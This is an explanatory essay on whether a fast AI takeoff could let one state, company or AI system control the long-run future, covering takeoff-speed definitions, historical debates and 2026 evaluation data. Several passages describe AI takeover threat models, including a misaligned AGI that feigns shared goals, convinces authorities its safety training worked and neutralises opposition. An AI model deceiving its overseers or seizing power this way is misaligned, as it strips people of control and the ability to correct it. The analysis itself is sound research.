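# Who Would Control the Long-Run Future After an AI Takeoff

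## The argument that an AI takeoff could decide the long-run future

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some AI researchers and philosophers think this period could settle the course of history for good. If it is short, the government, company or AI system that is ahead when it begins might gain power over everyone else and keep it. Others expect AI to spread as electricity did, through many firms and nearly every country, leaving nobody in charge. People have argued about versions of this question since the 1960s. It has lately become more practical because AI companies now hand much of their research to AI.

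### Terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The definition covers only effects, so a collection of narrow systems could meet it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

Takeoff speed refers to how long a takeoff lasts, and writers measure it from different starting points. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, researcher Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation,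 started earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), and ended at 100%. The report estimated that this would take about three years, and guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than one more. A forecaster can therefore call the same takeoff gradual by one definition and abrupt by the other.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. It is the most discussed possible cause of a fast takeoff. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, so it could include people surviving under a terrible regime that never ends.

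### What it would mean to control the long-run future

Controlling the long-run future means being able to settle which values, institutions and beings shape events for centuries or longer. This requires more than temporary rule or influence. Genghis Khan founded the largest land empire in history, but his grandsons went to war over it. The first people to plant wheat greatly changed the next ten thousand years, but they chose almost none of what followed. A reasonable test is to imagine that the supposed controller had different values. If the world five hundred years later would reflect those values instead, whatever other people did to resist, then the controller had control in this sense.

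One form such control could take is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term is neutral and covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. Even a moral code could count if enough people enforced it on one another.

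Bostrom thought a singleton could do things that a divided world cannot, such as ending arms races, but he worried that a bad one would have no independent states outside it. When a state goes wrong today, its people can leave, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Without other states, none of these remedies would work.

### From Good to Bostrom

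The argument usually starts from a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called the process an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the later disagreement is about that condition, which Vinge includes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* but many later writers leave out when they quote Good.

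Good's passage is about machines and people in general. In late 2008, the main subject became whether one machine, or one owner, could get far ahead of all the others. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky's case rested on a distinction between a process that makes improvements and the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did next to nothing to redesign natural selection. People invented science, but the human brain stayed as it was. An AI that could rewrite its own code could also improve the process that improves it, so each gain in ability would help it make the next. Yudkowsky expected little to happen until the AI passed the threshold at which it was strong enough to improve itself, and then runaway growth,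 or "foom".

Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to build better tools, and reveals itself only when it can undercut most industries at once. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson thought this was because tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

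In his closing post, Hanson thought it worth watching for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to worldwide growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He doubted "locality", the idea that a single project would grow this way while the rest of the world stood still. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, later described him as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, which is only half right.

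Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outpace each other than that AIs together will not outpace people. Hanson responded that AIs would need laws and institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by turning on humans. If Hanson is wrong, people could lose control of the future even if no single project gains control of it.

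In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom split the dispute into separate questions. On speed, he proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). He expected optimization power to rise steeply after "crossover", the point where the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. On power, the question was whether a single project would get to "dictate the future", as Grace (2014) put it in *Superintelligence 7*. In Bostrom's view, a project would first need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination, and would then have to use it to form a singleton.

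Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than anything before it on the subject. Grace, who was sympathetic to the book and ran a reading group on it, wrote out Bostrom's argument about speed step by step and did not think it held up. She used Google to show how far away crossover seemed. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time searching, so making search 10% faster would save them about 0.05% of their working time, and a feedback loop that weak would take a very long time to matter.

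### The five premises

The line of thought that runs from Good to Bostrom comes down to this:

1. AI progress becomes very fast.
2. A lead in AI then grows faster than rivals can close it.
3. A large enough lead gives its holder power over everyone else.
4. Some actor, human or artificial, is able and willing to use that power.
5. That actor can make the resulting control last.

If all five are true, an actor who is ahead during the takeoff could decide the long-run future. Each premise can fail even when the ones before it hold, and the doubts add up. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a person can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion is probably false.

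There is now some direct evidence for very fast progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Whether using AI to improve AI leads to an explosion depends partly on a number called r, the returns to research effort. New ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but better AI supplies more researchers to look for them. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

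Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take five weeks. One of many possible obstacles is computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether these tests must grow in step with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot set off an explosion.

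Fast progress could also help everyone equally, so that no one's lead would grow. Grace pointed out that copies of one AI might outperform all of humanity without giving anyone an advantage, because different owners would be running them for different purposes. She added that this usually happens with new technologies.

A growing lead does not yet give its holder power over other people's armies and factories. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace. But they acknowledge that even superhuman AI may have to wait for physical experiments and new supply chains.

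The years after 1945 show that it can be hard to tell which premise has failed. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not try to take over the world. One commenter on Grace's post thought it could have done so, which would mean it had enough power but no will to use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great deal of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. If so, the American lead was never large enough. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to use such an advantage, so human restraint in the 1940s may be a poor guide to what an AI would do.

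Every empire so far has ended. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be an exception, because surveillance and other security technologies could let it stop internal challengers from emerging. The result would be lock-in, where some values, rulers or institutions persist for an extremely long time.

### Three doctrines

Most people accept only some of the argument's premises. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' published views into three groups. The groups differ mainly in which premises they accept.

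Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. They argue that automated research would widen any lead, and that the leader could then develop military capabilities, such as cyberattacks on a rival's means of retaliation or defences against nuclear missiles, that would let it disarm opponents with little harm to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest example. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, opens with the claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Adherents assume that the builders will be able to control the superintelligence.

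Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful the result will be, but they deny that anyone will control it. They expect companies to build superintelligence before solving the alignment problem, the technical problem of making an AI act according to its operators' goals. The AI itself would then end up with the power. Despite its name, the doctrine also covers futures in which humanity survives in permanent subjection.

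The replacement doctrine is the view that AI will take over many or most human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, but that states and markets will remain.

| Premise | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very fast progress | Yes | Yes | Usually no, with notable exceptions |
| 2. A growing lead | Yes | Often yes, but not essential | Left open |
| 3. Power over everyone | Yes | Yes, for the AI | No |
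| 4. An able and willing actor | A state or company | A misaligned AI | Does not arise |
| 5. Lasting control | Yes, though perhaps not for the original winner | Yes | Does not arise |

Some adherents of the extinction doctrine expect people to hand over control bit by bit, as organisations that delegate more to AI outcompete those that delegate less. Many competing AI systems could bring this about with none of them far ahead, so the doctrine does not depend on a growing lead. Yudkowsky made the same point in his reply to Hanson. Even strong evidence against a runaway leader is therefore not evidence that humans will stay in charge.

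Even if a country won the AI race and became dominant, its government could lose power to a coup, and a democracy could cease to be one. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups," in which whoever controls a superintelligence pushes aside the government it was supposed to serve. An engineer with hidden access to the system might be able to do this.

The defining claim of the replacement doctrine is that no lead in AI gives power over everyone else, though people usually associate the doctrine with scepticism about AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both predict dramatic progress within a few years, but Amadori and colleagues place essays by both here because the futures they describe keep today's economic and geopolitical order more or less intact. The category is very broad, and it does look a little like a catch-all for everyone who expects neither conquest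 nor doom. Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

The paper acknowledges that many experts hedge, so its doctrines are better for sorting claims than people. For example, it cites Amodei under dominance for the view that a small lead could become insurmountable, under extinction for a 10–25% estimate of catastrophe (deliberate misuse included), and under replacement for his essay on AI's benefits.

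Governments may act on one of these doctrines long before anyone knows which is right. A country whose leaders believe in the dominance doctrine might go to extreme lengths to stop a rival's AI programme, even attacking it, and a rival that expected only ordinary automation would see no reason for the attack.

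## Why control of the future is different from commercial value

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that AI could settle who controls the long-run future years before economic growth changes, or years after. He thought forecasters should track how close that outcome is, rather than assume that AI would first make a great deal of money and speed up growth.

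### The point of no return

Kokotajlo calls this event the point of no return, the time after which people who want to change the long-run outcome have lost most of their ability to do so. He had in mind people working to reduce AI risk, but the idea applies equally to citizens trying to stop a coup.

The point of no return can come well before any AI gives orders. *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon release their own versions. The takeover might take years, but nobody can prevent it anymore. In the second, many weak, narrow AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and public debate has become so tribal that no government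 will take the risks seriously.

Only the first of these involves a superhuman AI. In the second, commercial success closes off the options. Both the second and the third can happen without anyone being in control.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that the loss might be gradual and might already have begun. This makes the point of no return hard to forecast, because people living through it could disagree about whether it had happened.

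### Two ways to define a slow takeoff

Economic growth is much easier to measure than control of the future. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used it to define takeoff speed in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the current rate, output takes about 23 years to double.

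Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. History mostly supports his view. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

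A slow takeoff in this sense could still be very quick. A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Over that year, AI output grows from one to three times human output, and total output grows from two to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so total output roughly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth takes it past a full doubling. This counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to most of it in five years.

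If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the same calculation would give a fast takeoff. The one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people did. With ordinary growth of 3%, the economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years.

Kokotajlo wanted a definition based on what people could see and do before it was too late. He looked at what he called the crucial period, the run-up to the first major point of no return that AI might cause, and counted a takeoff as slower the more of these conditions held:

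1. Smaller AI failures come before the catastrophic ones, so people can learn from them.
2. The AI systems that matter are diverse, as opposed to being adjusted copies of one model.
3. Many people are alarmed about the risks.
4. Many projects share in AI progress, with no small group far ahead.
5. The world has already become strange, with important changes coming fast.

The fifth condition in the definition of "slow" reflects the idea that in a slow takeoff AI has already changed the world a great deal by the time the most dangerous systems arrive, whereas in a fast one they arrive in a world much like today's.

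Kokotajlo admitted that his definition was imprecise, but said he preferred it to a precise measure of the wrong thing. A more serious problem is that judging how well the conditions held in the crucial period requires knowing when that period was, which depends on the point of no return. Statisticians could apply Christiano's test using published figures, but only after the doublings had happened. The five conditions seem more useful as a list of things to watch than as a way to settle bets.

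### Why either can come first

In his main argument, Kokotajlo treats a sharp acceleration of the world economy and a point of no return brought about by AI as two effects of AI capabilities. He thought it very unlikely that anything except AI would cause such an acceleration in the following twenty years. The order of the two effects depends on which skills each one requires and how long each takes to follow once AI has those skills.

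As a hypothetical example, suppose AI acquires the skills to transform the economy in year 0 and the skills to take political control in year 3. If the economy needs eight years to absorb the technology and seizing power takes one, AI takes control in year 4 and growth accelerates in year 8. If the economy needs only two years, growth comes first. Anyone who expects the takeover and the growth to happen together has to show that the skills are closely linked and the delays are similar.

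Kokotajlo suggested several reasons why people might lose control of the future before AI greatly changes the economy. Political or military skill might be easier for AI to acquire than the skills needed to automate an economy. The first very capable systems will probably be expensive, and employers won't replace many workers with AI until it is cheaper than they are. But a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant strategist. Conquest can also be faster than building the factories an automated economy would need. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, in which case it would add little to economic growth.

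A misaligned AI might at first only have to neutralise its opposition, not conquer anything. For instance, it could persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked, which many respected people would probably already be saying.

AI's economic effects may lag well behind its capabilities. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "diffusion gap" for the delay between AI becoming capable of nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI actually holding half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. These are one writer's guesses, but even a three-year gap would leave time for much to happen before growth statistics changed.

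Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, according to a review that Kokotajlo later added to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the LessWrong version of the essay. Christiano thought that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This argument challenges the assumption of a long delay, and it could be right for software even if it is wrong for robots.

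Another objection is that AI can be economically useful in many ways but can cause a point of no return in only a few, so some of the useful ones should come first. Kokotajlo replied that a noticeable economic acceleration might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that automating those tasks might well make at least one route to a point of no return possible. The 30% figure is a guess, and the strength of his reply depends largely on which tasks are automated.

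The causal argument shows convincingly that growth and control need not happen together, but it is much weaker evidence about which comes first. Kokotajlo lists only scenarios in which control comes first, and a determined critic could write an equally long list for the opposite order. He acknowledged that growth-first scenarios were also plausible, and called his own view a strong opinion that he held lightly.

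### Two scenarios

To show how badly the growth-based definition could mislead, Kokotajlo described two futures in which it gives the wrong answer.

In the first, new technology takes years to spread. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, many projects are competing, there have been several alarming failures, and the public is worried. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It quickly neutralises its opposition, and the point of no return passes while robots and self-driving cars developed several years earlier are still reaching customers. AI research then accelerates so sharply that far more advanced inventions arrive at about the same time as the robots. World economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a sustained period at 30%. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although people had years of warning.

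In the second, a government joins forces with a leading company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. Together they build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opposition. But it is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, and getting more computing power and getting round the restrictions on its use both take time. World output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow, even though a single project built the AGI and people had little chance to react.

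Running one of the systems in the second story day and night at human speed would cost about $88 million a year. No employer would pay that for office work, but a government could easily afford it.

In both futures, the point of no return comes before the boom. In the second, economists would record several years of orderly growth after the outcome was settled. The stories are not evidence that either future is likely, and both depend on the large assumption that an AI could neutralise its opposition quickly.

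### Europe before 1700

Kokotajlo used European expansion as a real example. By 1700, he wrote, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans, held forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and pushed around many kingdoms they did not rule. Meanwhile, world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. The usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution is 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In the year 1000, nobody could have said which culture would dominate the world, but Kokotajlo thought that by 1700 this was fairly clear and that people outside Europe could do little to change it.

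He gave the example in response to Christiano, who had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. If the comparison holds, the equivalent of the colonial conquests should come early, before growth looks unusual.

But 1700 is a debatable date for a point of no return. China and nearly all of India were still outside European rule, and European states took most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, with industrial weapons. The outcome may have been less settled in 1700 than it looks in hindsight.

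Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output in this period, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Someone watching the leading countries might therefore have noticed a change that was not visible in the world total. In response, Kokotajlo came to think that the case supported his view less than he had thought.

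The data for the ancient end of the trend are also shaky. According to the magazine Asterisk, all the estimates for the year 1 in the Maddison Project, a standard collection of historical GDP figures, come from a single 2009 paper. That paper had only one wheat price for a whole century of Roman Egypt.

Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy, because other cases might fit AI better and he was unsure what in colonial history would correspond to a failure of AI alignment. He also wondered whether the internet had already been the equivalent of sailing ships, with AI still to come as the equivalent of the steam engine. He concluded only that a point of no return before an economic boom would be consistent with history. That seems fair, and the example also suggests watching the places where a new technology is most advanced, since changes there are slow to show up in world totals.

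### Business adoption and hacking in 2026

Figures from 2026 allow a rough comparison between AI's spread through business and its progress in one skill that matters for power. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any of their functions. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41%, up from about 30% in February, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

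Other measures of AI use are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia early in the year and found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% in total over the next three.

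Progress in hacking has been much faster. An AI model first completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. On December 1 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

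The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now because of the institute's result (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

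In less than a year, AI went from successfully attacking an easy test network to successfully attacking a hard one, while the share of American businesses using it rose by about seven percentage points. We would expect this kind of mismatch from Kokotajlo's argument. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because it sets what AI can do in a laboratory against what ordinary firms do with it. AI's ability to do office work has also advanced further than its use in offices. A fairer test would compare business adoption with successful attacks on real, defended networks. Even the ability to break into a company's network falls far short of control over a country, let alone the long-run future.

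### Does revenue buy power anyway?

The most natural objection is that commercial value and power are hard to separate in practice, because advanced AI needs an enormous amount of expensive computing. A company with more revenue can buy more chips, train better models and earn still more. On this view, whoever ends up in control will have become very rich by then.

Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than world output. A company could earn $100 billion a year from AI, enough to pay for a great deal of computing, yet that would be less than a thousandth of world output. This is a good reason to watch the finances of AI companies, but it does not make world growth a reliable warning sign. Revenue can also buy political influence, as in Kokotajlo's example of profits that make a slowdown impossible.

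A project can also get computing power before it has any customers. Investors pay for computing years in advance when they expect large profits, and a government can requisition data centres, as in the second scenario. Whether reinvested AI income could eventually make one country or company dominant is a separate question.

Revenue does not reliably bring control either. A company that sells its best AI to everyone strengthens its customers and perhaps its rivals, and competition may push prices down until most of the benefit goes to users. The company's government can still tax it, regulate it or take it over.

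A company seeking power might give up revenue by keeping its best system for itself. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI cited safety and was preparing companies for autonomous attacks in the meantime. But no one could tell from sales figures alone whether a company was holding a model back for safety or keeping it for itself to gain power.

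## How takeoff speed changes the size of a lead

Time and capability are two measures of a developer's lead. The lead in time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and the lead in capability is how much better the leader's systems are today. During a takeoff, the two can move in opposite directions. People often treat them as the same thing because they rise and fall together when progress is steady.

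### Six months ahead

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and neither learns from the other. If we measure capability in years of progress at today's pace, the leader is half a year ahead in both time and capability. Then the leader reaches a point where progress becomes ten times faster. The follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point six months later.

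| Months since the leader sped up | Lead in time | Lead in capability (years of today's progress) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6 months | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 months | 2.75 |
| 6 or more | 6 months | 5 |

The lead in capability grows tenfold, to five years of progress at the old pace, although the follower is still only six months behind. The lead stays that large while both keep up the faster pace. If the leader then hits a limit, the follower catches up within six months. A leader who wants to use the advantage may therefore have only a short time to do so.

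Copying can shrink the lead a lot. Suppose everything the leader discovers reaches the follower after two months, through sales, leaks, theft or imitation. The lead in time falls to two months, which at the faster pace is worth 20 months of today's progress instead of five years. That is still more than three times the original gap of half a year. To bring the gap back to that size, the follower would have to copy each discovery within about 18 days, which means copying has to speed up as much as research does to keep the gap from growing.

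### Can a gradual takeoff produce a runaway leader?

In the example, each developer does all its own research. Real developers also use published papers, open software and one another's products. Kokotajlo at first overlooked how much this matters.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft" takeoff, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He thought that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could have taken over the world. As an example, he imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910, though one reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel. By his reasoning, if everything happens ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that size are already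 fairly common in technology, so a project would only have to keep one for a few years.

No country managed this during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's explanation was that spies and emigrants had decades to take ideas from whole economies, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation for the short time that mattered.

A few months later he found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. He compared two developers who share nothing to two identical cars accelerating up the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. Public ideas are like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance between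 the cars grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks a lot.

For example, suppose the leader gains 100 useful ideas a year, 90 of them public and 10 secret, while its rival gains only the public ones. At that rate, 270 secrets amount to a three-year lead. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 900 ideas a year, and the same 270 secrets amount to a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 2,700 secrets to be three years ahead again, which would take about another 24 years at its new rate of 100 secrets a year.

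This greatly weakens the original argument. Faster progress reduces the lead time a project needs, but it also reduces the lead time the project has by about the same proportion. A project that had a tenth of the necessary lead before the takeoff would still have about a tenth during it. One reader asked whether power might depend on the number of secret ideas rather than on time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and called his model "a bit janky".

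He did not give up the conclusion altogether. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. In the invented example, a leader that keeps 300 of its 1,000 new ideas a year secret would be about 15 months ahead after three years, even if it started with no lead, while one that keeps only 100 secret would be four months ahead. The share of research that one project does privately therefore seems to matter more than the overall speed. Christiano, who doubted that a company could do this, agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

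Another reader pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up along with the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

Christiano argued that secrecy also costs money, because a company that refuses to sell its inventions will have less to spend on research than rivals that sell theirs. This cost would be especially high in a booming economy, where investors who could afford to fund the leader one year might be unable to afford it the next. But a company can sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also pay for a secret project by taxing everyone else's AI business.

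### Why progress might become ten times faster

Once an AI system can do research as well as an expert, its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one test of AI research skills, models used about half a million tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

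Better software then lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which find further improvements. Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version of the model, software quality A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ − β). λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. When r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.

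Chan and colleagues take their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, from a study of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling after full automation would take about 76% as long as the previous one, so the second would take 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. Nine doublings would take around 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. The figure of a tenfold pace within about a year and a half comes from this calculation.

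The same formula shows how a six-month lead could grow. Suppose the follower fully automates its research six months after the leader does, and neither copies the other. Today, six months of software progress multiplies efficiency by about 2.5. By the leader's seventeenth month, its software would be about 40 times as efficient as the follower's, a gap of roughly two years of today's progress. This is less than the five years in the table because the pace would have reached ten times its old level only at the end.

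But these numbers are uncertain. The formula gives infinite progress in about month 19, so it shouldn't be taken literally. r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those are. The 90% ranges around the three estimates of r are also wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from a period when developers were also adding computing power very quickly, so some of the gains that seem to come from research may come from the added computing power, which would make the true r lower. The true r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the initial training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve more than millions of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of authors publishing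 in a field as a stand-in for the amount of research.

An older model, from the Open Philanthropy report, gives a sense of how much the feedback loop matters. It starts from a guess that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing power in training as AI able to do a fifth of them. (Effective computing power counts better software as well as more chips.) In the model, human researchers alone took about 12 years to close that gap. When AI helped with the research and the wider economy, it took about five years, or a median of three after allowing for uncertainty about the inputs. The middle 80% of those results ran from under one year to more than 12.

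### What could slow it down

Researchers may need more computing power to test new ideas as AI models grow. Better algorithms alone do not solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. One solution would be to learn more from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but not others.

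Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Data has mattered a great deal so far. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. In mathematics and programming, AI can now produce its own training data, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked. AI research has many tasks that a computer can check this way, but biology has fewer because checking a result often means waiting for cells to grow.

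Tasks that AI cannot do can limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly but people still had to do the other 10% at their usual speed, research as a whole would become only ten times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Some theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still produce an explosion, but there is little evidence about which tasks will be automated last.

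A large training run can take three months or more. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a three-month run would span two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the model would be badly out of date before it was finished. Developers can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

All of these obstacles would slow the follower as well as the leader, though not always equally. If chips are the main constraint, a rival that steals all of the leader's ideas may still fall behind because it has too few chips to test or use them. A few good leaks could be enough for the rival to catch up if ideas are the main constraint.

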